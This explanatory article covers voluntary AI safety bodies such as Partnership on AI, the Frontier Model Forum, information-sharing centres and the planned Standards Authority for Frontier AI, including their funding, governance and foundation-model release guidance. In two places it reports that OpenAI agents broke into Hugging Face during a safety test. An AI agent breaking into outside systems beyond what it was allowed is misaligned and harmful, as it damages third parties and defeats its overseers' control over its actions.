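# Partnership on AI and industry information-sharing bodies as venues for setting AI safety practices

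## What voluntary AI bodies are and how their rules get force

Voluntary AI bodies are organisations in which companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) agree on safety practices or warn one another of dangers. Some publish recommendations, while others pass confidential warnings between companies' security staff. These bodies have no legal power to make members comply. Companies join by choice, can leave, and can disregard recommendations they helped write while remaining members.

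These bodies matter a good deal in the United States, where the federal government mostly leaves the largest developers to regulate themselves. After White House talks in September 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country would keep that approach.

Firms in sectors such as banking and electricity exchange warnings of security threats through member organisations called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). The National Council of ISACs, which dates from 2003, coordinates these centres. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded Partnership on AI in 2016, according to its *Progress Through Partnership*. This non-profit drafts recommendations with universities, civil-society groups and media organisations. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that dates from 2023, admits only companies able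 to develop or deploy the most capable models. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC to share warnings of AI security threats, though a private body had already taken that name. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies were still planning the newest body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), in September 2026 and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

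Most of the debate in and around these bodies concerns foundation models and frontier models. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many uses, such as answering a shop's customers and writing software. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability of its time.

The phrase "at or near" leaves room for dispute, and the Frontier Model Forum has already changed its definition of a frontier model once. Google's founding announcement in 2023, *Frontier Model Forum*, counted only models that exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models". Read literally, that covers a model only while it is ahead of all others. The Forum's *Our mission* gives a looser definition, under which a general-purpose model qualifies if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company can therefore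 qualify without having the most capable current model. The Forum widened the definition to bring in more firms that could contribute.

### Guidance, standards, self-regulation and law

One example of a safety practice is testing a model before release. The developer's staff or hired outsiders try to get the model to do dangerous things, such as help with a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The developer then uses the results to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Nearly everyone in the field recommends some version of this, but they disagree about what kind of rule it should be.

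Guidance is a published set of recommended practices that no law requires anyone to follow. In 2023, for example, Partnership on AI published guidance on releasing foundation models safely. If guidance recommends testing a model for particular dangers before release, a developer that skips the test breaks no rule and may not have to tell anyone. Some developers have gone further and written testing into their own policies. Companies began publishing these protocols in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The protocols set out how a company will evaluate its models for severe risks and what it will do to reduce them. Each company writes its own protocol and can change it.

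A technical standard is more exact than guidance and takes longer to make. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo that compares company safety policies with formal standards, explains that standards bodies develop international standards by consensus, a recognised body approves them, and experts review them every few years. A testing standard would specify which dangers to test for, how hard the testers must try, and what they must write down, all of which guidance tends to leave open. An auditor could then compare two companies' results knowing that both had tested in roughly the same way. A standard is still voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it.

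A standard for frontier AI is being developed. In *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) invited industry, government, academia and civil society to help draft a framework for managing the risks peculiar to frontier AI. INCITS, an ANSI-accredited committee for information-technology standards, is hosting the drafting, and the Frontier Model Forum's executive director has publicly backed the effort. Formal standards often take 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. On that timing, a standard begun in mid-2026 would be published between the end of 2027 and mid-2029.

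Self-regulation means that an industry writes its own rules and enforces them on its members. In its strict form it needs a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces the rules, often under a government supervisor. FINRA does this for brokerage firms in the United States. It can fine a firm or bar it from the business, and it is supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under a similar body for AI, a developer that released a model without testing it would face a penalty. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modelled their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) on FINRA. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed reports that SAFA would set standards for testing models before release, but its planners have not said what enforcement powers it would have. Without such powers or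 a government supervisor, SAFA would resemble FINRA in structure but have little of its ability to make firms comply.

People also use the word for much looser arrangements. On September 29, 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI) signed an accord on frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

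- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

Trump called the accord morally binding. It created no new legal duty, although its text leaves open the possibility that lawmakers will codify the measures. In December the signatories set deadlines to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary. The deadlines do make the promises easier to check, since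 anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has an auditor.

A law binds every company in its jurisdiction, including those that never joined a voluntary body. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and the European Commission can fine providers that don't. In the United States, the states have moved first. Recent and pending state laws include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on an OpenAI proposal. OpenAI wants a federal framework that would codify those laws and then override the states.

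### Three questions to ask of any body

An industry body has only companies as members. The Frontier Model Forum is one example, funded by its members' fees and governed by a board of their representatives. According to the Forum's *Membership*, a firm must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. This requirement excludes consumer groups and nearly all universities. In a multi-stakeholder body, companies, civil-society groups, academics and sometimes media organisations draft norms together. Partnership on AI is a body of this type, and it says in its *About Us* that it is not a trade group.

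The argument for limiting membership to companies is that the people who know how frontier models work are mostly employees of the firms that build them. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, accepts that laboratory expertise should inform the rules but argues that firms that might profit from weak oversight should not write them. It adds that developers have gone back on safety commitments over the past year. It calls for mandatory standards under government authority, which no voluntary body can supply, whatever its membership. Including members from outside the industry only partly addresses the objection to firms writing the rules. Those members can object to a weak draft, but their ability to stop it depends on who has voting rights and who funds the body.

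People outside a voluntary body can use the guidance it publishes. A journalist can ask a company why it did something else, and a legislator can copy the guidance. Some information, though, has to stay confidential. If a company finds that attackers have a way around its model's safeguards, its competitors need to know at once, but the method should not become public. Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), which go back to a presidential directive of 1998, exist to share such warnings. The National Council of ISACs' *About NCI* describes daily and weekly calls between their operations staff, along with daily reports and requests for information. Because the warnings are confidential, outsiders can hardly judge whether they were useful or whether members held back the embarrassing ones. The Frontier Model Forum has taken on both jobs, identifying best practices and helping its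 members share information.

A member that ignores guidance may face no consequences. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for evaluating severe risks, and four more joined them later. METR counted twelve companies that had published one. The others faced no penalty because the commitments were voluntary. This is a fairly weak result, given that the companies had only promised to publish a document, and the count doesn't show whether the twelve follow their protocols.

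### Why competitors cooperate on safety

AI companies compete for customers, staff and investors, but one reason for them to cooperate is that an accident at one company harms the rest. Voters and legislators seldom distinguish finely between laboratories, so a disaster with one firm's model could bring restrictions on all of them. Events in 2026 partly support this. During a safety test, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. The incident added urgency to the joint plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for SAFA, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents. On September 15, at a time of rising public fear about AI, OpenAI confirmed the work on a standards body, as The Straits Times reported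 in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The incidents cannot fully explain the plan, since the companies had also been seeking a framework with the government and turned to a body of their own when that effort stalled.

Shared weaknesses give companies another reason to share information. Developers build their models with similar methods and train them on overlapping data, so a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others. A company that reports such a trick helps its competitors, but it can expect reports in return, and each report may alert the recipient to a weakness before an attacker exploits it.

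Being careful alone also puts a laboratory at a disadvantage. If one laboratory spends two months testing a model while its rival releases a similar one at once, the careful laboratory pays for the tests and loses customers in the meantime. It also shares in the public's anger if the rival's model does harm. If both test for two months, neither falls behind. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have made a version of this argument to governments. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reported their view that shared industry practices, alongside government oversight, could help to avoid a competitive "race to the bottom". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body even before that, according to The Information's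 *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

But once everyone else has agreed to test for two months, a company that quietly tests for two weeks gains more than it would have without the agreement. An agreement among competitors therefore needs some way to make them comply.

### How a voluntary rule gains force

Reputation can give a voluntary rule some force when outsiders publicly compare companies. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for example, the Future of Life Institute judged that companies' safety frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. A customer or an insurer can write the rule into a contract, so that a company that breaks it risks losing the business or paying damages. A voluntary body can expel a member, but this hurts only if members receive something they cannot get elsewhere,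 such as early warning of an attack. A government can also write the rule into a law or its accompanying documents, which may happen when a voluntary body helps draft them. Partnership on AI, for example, contributed in 2025 to the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act.

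## Partnership on AI: members, money and control

Partnership on AI drafts its recommendations with people from outside the industry, but technology companies founded it and supplied 53% of its income in 2025, so critics have asked how much say the outsiders have. The digital-rights group Access Now resigned in 2020 after about a year as a member.

### Founding

The five founding companies announced the Partnership on AI on September 28, 2016. DeepMind, a London AI laboratory owned by Google, also took part, so some accounts list six founders. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind became interim co-chairs.

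Accounts differ on whether Apple was a founder. Silicon Republic's *Baidu becomes first Chinese company to join US-led AI ethics group* says Apple joined in 2017, and an Apple executive, Tom Gruber, joined the board that January. But Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* lists Apple among the companies whose multi-year grants first supported the body, and among its original directors. Both accounts can be right, because the first full board formed after the partnership was announced.

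Terah Lyons, a former White House technology adviser, became the first executive director in October 2017. The board that year included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

### Seats, fees and staff

The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from non-profit organisations. The first board had six of each. Amazon, Apple, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft each had one seat, and Google and DeepMind shared a seat that passes between them every year. The other six directors came from civil-society groups, universities and philanthropy.

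By December 2025 the board had 17 directors. Seven worked for Amazon, Apple, Capital One, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine came from other organizations, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the BBC, the Ford Foundation and Brown University. The roster listed no employer for the remaining director, Lama Nachman.

The board approves the Partnership's overall research and strategy, and it must approve every new partner. Companies that join, unlike non-profits, must make a charitable contribution each year. The governance rules do not require new partners to adopt any recommendation.

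Partnership on AI does not publish what each company pays. Wired's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) divided the body's projected revenue of $8.1 million among its 23 for-profit members and estimated that each contributed low to mid six figures. The division gives an average of about $350,000, which is probably too high because foundations supplied part of the money and actual revenue was below $8.1 million in both 2019 and 2020.

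Companies make up a far larger share of the board than of the membership. Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 141 partners, of which only about two dozen are companies. The rest are mostly universities, research institutes, charities, advocacy groups, foundations and media organisations. The total is slightly inflated because Google, Google.org and DeepMind are listed separately.

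Partnership on AI's employees do most of the writing. It had 28 employees in 2024, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), down from 38 in 2020. Steering committees of partners and outside experts advise on particular subjects. The committee on safety-critical AI helped shape Partnership on AI's guidance for releasing foundation models.

### Where the money comes from

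The tax return for 2024, the latest available, lists revenue of $9.0 million, of which $8.4 million was donations and most of the rest was rent. The return does not separate corporate gifts from foundation gifts, but the annual report for 2025 lists that year's revenue as 53% corporate and 47% philanthropic. The Partnership spent 79% of its budget on programmes, research and policy, 13% on administration and 8% on fundraising.

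The yearly figures in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, which draws on the body's tax filings, show how its finances have changed:

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
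| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

Partnership on AI took in far more money in its first two years than it could spend. It then ran a deficit for five years in a row and used up more than half of its net assets. The remainder at the end of 2024 would have covered about ten months of spending. The organisation was therefore better able to withstand the loss of a large donor in 2018 than it is now.

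It also relies heavily on large donors. US charities of this type must show that their support comes from a broad public, so they report on their tax form how much each large donor gave above 2% of the charity's total support over five years. For Partnership on AI, this threshold was about $700,000. The amounts above it totaled $15.0 million, or 45% of the $33.3 million in gifts from 2020 to 2024. Large donors' full share was higher, because the $15.0 million excludes the first $700,000 from each of them. The public return does not name these donors, who could be companies or foundations.

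Foundations that fund the Partnership can also have influence. In May 2026 Partnership on AI (2026) announced a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, a joint fund of ten foundations. Lori McGlinchey of the Ford Foundation, one of the ten, sits on the Partnership's board.

### Access Now's resignation

When Access Now joined, it wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights. It also warned that ethical principles were only a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow.

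Access Now resigned in a letter dated October 13, 2020. One of its two main reasons was that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. Access Now wrote that it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically.

The second reason was a disagreement over policy. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. It also wanted human rights impact assessments and firm limits on use, while others preferred an approach based on ethics or risk. Members' views differed so widely, it wrote, that the resulting publications were of little use for its priorities. It accepted that the Partnership's work could not be aligned with its positions.

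The second reason would have applied even if companies had given no money. A body that seeks agreement between technology companies and their critics is unlikely to call for a ban on a technology that some of its members sell. An organisation that wants such a ban may do better to lobby governments, and Access Now pointed out that more public authorities were becoming open to a ban. The first reason is more damaging, because influencing companies is a large part of the Partnership's purpose.

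Lyons replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* that the body worked closely with technology companies to adjust their behaviour, and she spoke of the results as still to come. That was a fair answer for a young organisation, but the Partnership was by then four years old, and her answer did not rebut Access Now's complaint that it had seen no such change.

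Other critics of the industry stayed. The ACLU, the AI Now Institute, Article 19 and Data & Society were still on the partner list for 2025. Their presence shows that they saw some value in membership, but not that companies listened to them.

Lyons left soon afterwards, in January 2021. Rebecca Finlay, a board member, became interim head and then, that October, chief executive. The basic division of power did not change. Companies and non-profits had held equal numbers of seats from the start, so the equal split was not a concession to Access Now. The chair still came from a founding company. Horvitz of Microsoft held the post until at least 2023, and Jerremy Holland of Apple had succeeded him by 2024.

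Seats reserved for non-profits do not necessarily go to advocacy organisations. Partnership on AI's *Meet the Team*, from around 2021, lists a board on which the ACLU and PolicyLink were the only advocacy organisations represented. The other outside directors came from Harvard, Ohio State University and the MacArthur Foundation.

In 2025 the Partnership added the SAIGE Council, a standing group of researchers and other experts. Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* describes the council's purpose as keeping the work independent and rigorous. The council may improve the drafts, but its role is advisory.

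### Baidu's exit

Baidu, the Chinese search company, had joined in October 2018 as the first member from China. Its departure became public in June 2020, a few months before Access Now's. In the Wired article, quoted by Slashdot (2020), Lyons said Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to resume its membership in 2021. Baidu said it shared the body's vision and was discussing renewal.

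Cost alone is a weak explanation for Baidu's exit. Baidu had revenue of $15.4 billion in 2019, roughly 50,000 times a contribution of $300,000. It did leave in the first year of the pandemic, and companies cut even small expenses in bad years. But Wired's report on the exit also described worsening relations between the United States and China. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the Eurasia Group consultancy, told the magazine that China and AI had become "a hot potato" after Baidu joined. Neither Baidu nor the Partnership gave politics as the reason, so the motive remains uncertain.

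Baidu was not on the 2025 partner list. Its loss left the Partnership without a major Chinese developer, which weakens any claim that its guidance reflects a worldwide consensus. The Partnership still has some link to China through Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation that joined in 2025.

### Membership and programme since 2024

Membership has continued to grow since October 2018, when it stood at more than 70 organisations. Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 24* (2025) gives 128 partners in 16 countries, though the body reported 126 elsewhere for the same year. Thirteen more joined in 2025, which matches the 141 names on the latest list. The newcomers included the Korea AI Safety Institute, a government body, and Thorn, which works against child sexual abuse.

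OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are partners, but Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI are not, although all three signed the White House accord of September 2026. Partnership on AI's guidance is therefore only outside advice to some leading developers.

Finlay was still chief executive in May 2026. The Partnership's programme covers AI safety, public policy, labour and the economy, involving affected people in design, and the effects of AI on human relationships and trust. In 2025 the Partnership published three reports on AI agents and set up two committees, one for Europe and one on the use of AI inside large companies. The committee on company use includes an executive of Salesforce, which is not on the partner list. In February 2026 the Partnership planned a forum on company use with JPMorganChase, one of its corporate partners.

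### Whether funders set the agenda

The Partnership's main answer to the charge that companies buy influence is that companies cannot earmark their regular contributions for a project. The money goes into general funds, and the governance rules classify it as a gift with nothing owed in return. This prevents a company from paying for a particular report and expecting a say in its findings, but a company that dislikes the Partnership's work can still give less the following year, or nothing. In one respect a general gift gives a donor more leverage, because losing it affects every programme.

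Companies share control over the Partnership's research topics, because the board approves the research strategy and companies are entitled to half of its seats. A subject that all the company directors opposed would have difficulty getting approved. Some topics that are awkward for companies have still been included. A 2025 report argued that the industry's transparency efforts largely leave out AI's effects on workers. Earlier, the Partnership opposed using algorithms to assess the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial. That position probably did little harm to its funders, because such tools were not central to their businesses.

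No single company can formally veto a Partnership on AI text. Under the organization's rules, directors do not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects, even when a recommendation is bad for the founding companies' profits. Partners may contribute to the work but may "never individually dictate" it. But staff have less freedom than these rules suggest. The board approves the chief executive's salary, and a chief executive who depends on donors to renew their gifts has reason to avoid a fight with them.

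The conflict-of-interest policy does little about this. According to the Partnership on AI tax return, a director with a financial interest in a proposed transaction must disclose it to the board. The return's description of the policy does not mention directors whose employers would have to change their products to follow a recommendation. The return classes 17 of the 19 voting directors in 2024 as independent, but for tax purposes this mainly means that the Partnership does not pay them or do business with them, so someone who works for a corporate donor can qualify.

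Outsiders cannot easily check whether companies have softened a draft. VentureBeat noted in 2020 that the Partnership rarely revealed which members had contributed to a policy paper. The Partnership's public reports on synthetic media and AI failures are more open, since they name the companies involved. Publishing successive drafts with the comments on each would do much more to address the charge that companies soften them.

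Criticism of a funder by name is harder to find. The summaries of the Partnership's work in its annual report for 2025 identify failings across the industry without singling out any donor. A body that needs companies' cooperation has a respectable reason to avoid naming them, because they may stop sharing information if they expect a public rebuke. Still, readers of the summaries can't tell which companies have these failings.

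This evidence does not prove that companies dictate the Partnership's texts. It is more plausible that their money and votes limit how far the Partnership will confront them. Access Now's letter does not settle the matter, since it never mentioned funding. Access Now complained that member companies did not change, and companies that can ignore a recommendation without consequences have little need to block it.

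## Partnership on AI's guidance for releasing foundation models

Partnership on AI took about a year to draft its guidance on releasing foundation models and another year to revise it. Most of the large American developers had an employee in the working group, so the text gives a fair idea of what companies and outside experts will agree to when nobody has to comply.

### Drafting and revision

The work began in late 2022, when the Partnership formed a steering committee on safety-critical AI. Its members came from Anthropic, DeepMind, IBM and Meta, and from outside organisations such as the ACLU and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. In April 2023 the Partnership announced in *PAI Is Collaboratively Developing Shared Protocols for Large-Scale AI Model Safety* that it would develop "Shared Protocols" for releasing large models responsibly. It started with release because how a company releases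 a model affects how far the model spreads and what harm follows. It thought voluntary norms were worth pursuing because nobody yet knew the technology's full effects. IBM hosted the first workshop on April 11 and 12, which the Partnership's *Responsible Generative AI* had advertised as a meeting of AI laboratories with civil society and academics.

Over the summer the Partnership's staff developed the text with a working group of 15 people, who are listed on the guidance's website, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. Eight worked for Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five came from universities, research institutes and think tanks, and two were the Partnership's own employees. The ACLU had a seat on the steering committee but not in the working group. Apple's representative, Jerremy Holland, was also chair of the Partnership's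 board by the time the guidance came out. The Partnership has a rule against directors deciding a project's substance, but he was evidently still allowed to help write the guidance.

The Partnership released the first version in London on October 24, 2023, eight days before the UK government's AI Safety Summit opened. By then it was calling the document "guidance" instead of "Shared Protocols". Partnership on AI (2023) invited public comments until January 15, 2024, and expected to publish an update that spring.

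The Partnership took longer to update the guidance. In April 2024 it held a workshop on open models with the code-sharing site GitHub, and in July it published the results. In November it issued three checklists, each for one common kind of release. According to *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, its announcement of the checklists, the main change came from public comments. The 2023 version addressed only model providers, the organisations that train foundation models. Commenters stressed that responsibility spreads as more people obtain and adapt the models, so the Partnership added duties for those who adapt, host or build on open models. The announcement does not identify the commenters. Developers had an obvious interest in sharing responsibility, as did anyone worried about what happens to a model after its release.

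The comments had little visible effect on the original recommendations. Partnership on AI's October 2023 list has 22 guidelines, and the November 2024 frontier checklist has the same 22 under the same headings.

### How the guidance works

A provider starts on the website by choosing one of three capability levels:

- specialised models, which do one narrow task, such as generating music
- advanced models, which include chatbots, image generators and scientific models open to serious misuse
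- frontier models, which significantly advance on the current state of the art

The provider then chooses one of four types of release. In an open release, the provider publishes at least the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. In a restricted release, the provider keeps the weights and lets people use the model through its own website or an API, an interface for requests from other software. A model in closed development stays inside the company, apart from limited outside testing. A research release demonstrates a technique and would need much more work before commercial use.

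The website then displays the guidelines for that combination of model and release type. Five apply to a specialised model in closed development, 19 to an advanced model with open weights, and all 22 to a frontier model on restricted release. A provider that later expands a model's abilities substantially should go through the guidelines again.

Under each guideline, the Partnership lists baseline practices, which are the suggested minimum, and recommended practices, which go further. The full frontier checklist, *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, contains about 60 baseline practices and 40 recommended ones. One guideline concerns the "pre-systems card", a document that sets out how a company will test a model and manage its risks. The baseline is to write the card before research begins and submit it to regulators where the law requires that. Showing the card to independent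 experts and writing a "safety case" that explains why the model is safe enough to develop are only recommended. In most countries, a company can therefore meet the minimum without showing the card to anyone outside it.

### Two checklists compared

The November 2024 checklist for offering a frontier model through an API differs in most respects from the one for publishing the weights of a general-purpose chatbot.

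| Subject | Frontier model, restricted release | Advanced model, open release |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | Forecast the model's abilities, start at a small scale, write a pre-systems card | No separate item |
| Training data | Reduce bias | Remove harmful material, including child sexual abuse material |
| Testing | Internal tests, outside evaluators, repeated attacks by internal and external testers | Internal and outside tests, including attempts to undo the safeguards by further training |
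| Preventing misuse | Terms of use, identity checks, content filters, caps on requests | A licence that bans harmful uses, safeguards that are hard to remove |
| Tracing misuse | No separate item | A digital "fingerprint" in the model |
| After release | Monitor use; restrict, suspend or retire the model | Watch public forums and user reports; stop hosting the model or change its licence |
| Effects on society | Pay for data workers, human rights, environmental effects, job losses | No separate items |

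Most of the differences arise from how much control the developer keeps after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see how people use it, block a customer, or switch the model off. Once a company has published the weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on a private computer. Partnership on AI acknowledges in the open-release checklist that the developer then cannot withdraw systems that others have built. The open-release practices therefore concentrate on what the developer can do before release. Excluding harmful images from the training data, for instance, makes it harder for users to get the model to produce them. A filter offers less protection because anyone who has the weights can remove it.

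The guidance includes items on early planning because a model much more capable than its predecessors may have dangerous abilities that nobody expected. Its developer should try to forecast them and test small versions first. The developer of a chatbot that resembles existing ones can rely partly on what was learned from earlier models.

Neither reason explains the last row, because data workers need a living wage and training uses electricity whether or not a company publishes the weights. The website still includes pay, human rights and environmental effects in its list of 19 guidelines for advanced, open models. The newer checklist for these models has 15 "mitigations" but omits all three subjects, so a developer that downloads only the checklist would miss them.

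The newer checklist is also less strict and less exact, though it brought in more kinds of companies. It does not separate baseline from recommended practices. The website includes testing an open chatbot before release in its minimum practices, while the checklist lists it as something providers "can" do.

### Who does what with an open model

*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) sets out the 15 mitigations from the April 2024 workshop. The value chain is the series of organisations a model passes through on its way to users. For each mitigation, the checklist names one or more lead actors and often others who should support them.

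| Actor | Example | Mitigations led | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Meta, with Llama 3 | 12 | Filter data, test and document the model, build in safeguards |
| Model adapter | LMSYS, which turned Llama into Vicuna | 1 | Add safeguards suited to the new use |
| Hosting service | Hugging Face, GitHub | 5 | Moderate the models on the site, act against violators |
| Application developer | Midjourney | 6 | Filter outputs, label AI-made content, monitor use |

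The numbers add up to more than 15 because some mitigations have several leads.

Srikumar and colleagues use sexual images of real people made without their consent as an example of how safeguards can be divided. The provider can screen such material out of the training data, and the provider and the adapter can both add filters. A hosting service can remove models that someone has tailored to make these images, and an application developer can detect attempts and let users report them. Social media platforms can limit the spread of images that get past these safeguards. None of these steps is reliable on its own, and an offender who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer avoids several of them.

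Providers still lead on 12 of the 15 mitigations, so the revision removed few of their responsibilities. The limited role for adapters is harder to justify, because an adapter retrains a model for a new purpose and can weaken its safeguards in the process, deliberately or by accident. Under the checklist, adapters lead only on safeguards for particular uses and support seven other mitigations, including testing. Srikumar and colleagues accept that adapters may deserve closer attention from policymakers as this part of the industry matures.

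The Partnership acknowledges that some of the measures are weak. Usually only the owner of a model can enforce its licence, and legal action costs money. There was no robust way to watermark AI-written text in 2024. A hosting service can suspend a registered user who uploads a harmful model but has little control over people who download it. The service could review models before they go online, but the Partnership warns in the checklist that this may turn it from a neutral platform into a publisher.

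That last caution is in the interest of GitHub, which co-hosted the workshop and is a hosting service. In *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024), GitHub counted some 1.6 million repositories of AI-related projects on its site, and reviewing even a small part of them would be expensive. The caution is still reasonable, and people from the ACLU, Mozilla and several universities also attended the workshop.

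### How much of it an outsider could check

None of the 22 guidelines contains a numerical threshold. Around nine include a baseline practice that an outsider could confirm from public material. These cover:

- a list of the model's "key ingredients", such as its computing power and training data
- documentation for application developers
- terms of use
- findings from adversarial testing
- a channel for reporting incidents
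- a channel for feedback
- environmental reporting
- labels for AI-made media
- findings on severe risks to jobs

Even here, the outsider could mostly confirm only that something exists. For example, the ingredient list "can include" computing power and training data, so a company could leave out both and still claim to have met the guideline. An auditor with access to company records could check a few more guidelines, such as whether data workers earn more than the local living wage. The rest depend on adjectives that companies can interpret differently. Two companies could disagree completely about what makes a test "comprehensive" or security "rigorous", and both could say that they follow the guidance.

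The company also decides which list applies to it. The website gives GPT-4, Claude and Llama as examples of advanced models, even though GPT-4 was widely regarded as the most capable model available when the guidance came out. Its only example of a frontier model is "extremely large multimodal models", with no product named. The strictest list therefore seems to have been meant for future systems, and it is unclear which model would have been the first to need it. One criterion for a frontier model is the ability to take actions in the real world. Read strictly, this would now cover many ordinary products, because companies have since built agents on top of their chatbots.

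Partnership on AI's checklist for frontier models in closed development has a more serious gap. It contains eight of the 22 guidelines, and none of the eight covers monitoring a model in use or reporting incidents. The omission matters because the Partnership offers the checklist for models that companies build directly into their products, where failures can affect millions of people. A model can also do damage when no customer is using it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

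### Whether anyone follows it

No company in the working group appears to have promised to follow the guidance. Employees of Meta, Microsoft, Google, IBM and Intel wrote messages of support, which the Partnership published, but they praised the text and the Partnership's process for producing it. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president for AI research, came closest to describing a use for the guidance. She wrote that the Partnership's leadership had helped companies like Meta to determine the best approach to open and closed releases. According to the Partnership's website, the guidance does not represent the views of the people and organisations that contributed.

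In 2023, Partnership on AI planned to gather a group that would apply the guidance and publish case examples every year. Its list of publications in this line of work, which runs from October 2023 to November 2024, includes no such examples. Companies carry out many of the recommended practices, such as testing models before release and publishing documentation. But several of them did so before the guidance existed, and their employees helped write it, so the guidance may record what companies were already doing as much as it changed their behaviour.

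### Open release

The Partnership is most cautious about publishing the weights of a frontier model. It recommends that providers begin with staged or restricted access, and it allows open release later "if adequate safeguards are demonstrated". It does not define adequate safeguards or name anyone to judge them, and the website gives no list of practices for releasing a frontier model's weights.

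Its advice to governments is more favorable to open models. In a submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, Partnership on AI (2024) argued that open models should face special restrictions only where evidence shows that they pose a risk that closed models do not. This additional risk is called marginal risk. If a closed chatbot would give a criminal the same help as an open one, restricting the open one achieves little. The Partnership conceded in the same document that publishing weights is irreversible and that monitoring afterwards is difficult, both of which matter most for frontier models.

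The two positions are compatible, since a company can be more careful than the law requires, but together they leave the decision to the company. They hold that a developer should wait until it has shown that its safeguards work, and that a government should not intervene until it has evidence of additional harm. For a model whose abilities are still uncertain, that evidence may emerge only after the weights are public.

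### The case for voluntary guidance, and its weak point

The Partnership argues for tailoring its guidance because models differ too much for one set of rules. A music generator and a frontier chatbot don't carry the same risks, and a small research group that had to follow all 22 guidelines might never publish anything. The Partnership defends voluntary guidance mainly because companies were releasing models in 2023 with no law in place, and a voluntary text could give them a benchmark at once. It could also revise the text as evidence came in, which is harder with a statute. Esha Bhandari of the ACLU, a member of the steering committee, supported the guidance on roughly these grounds, as a contribution to public discussion while updated regulation was still urgently needed.

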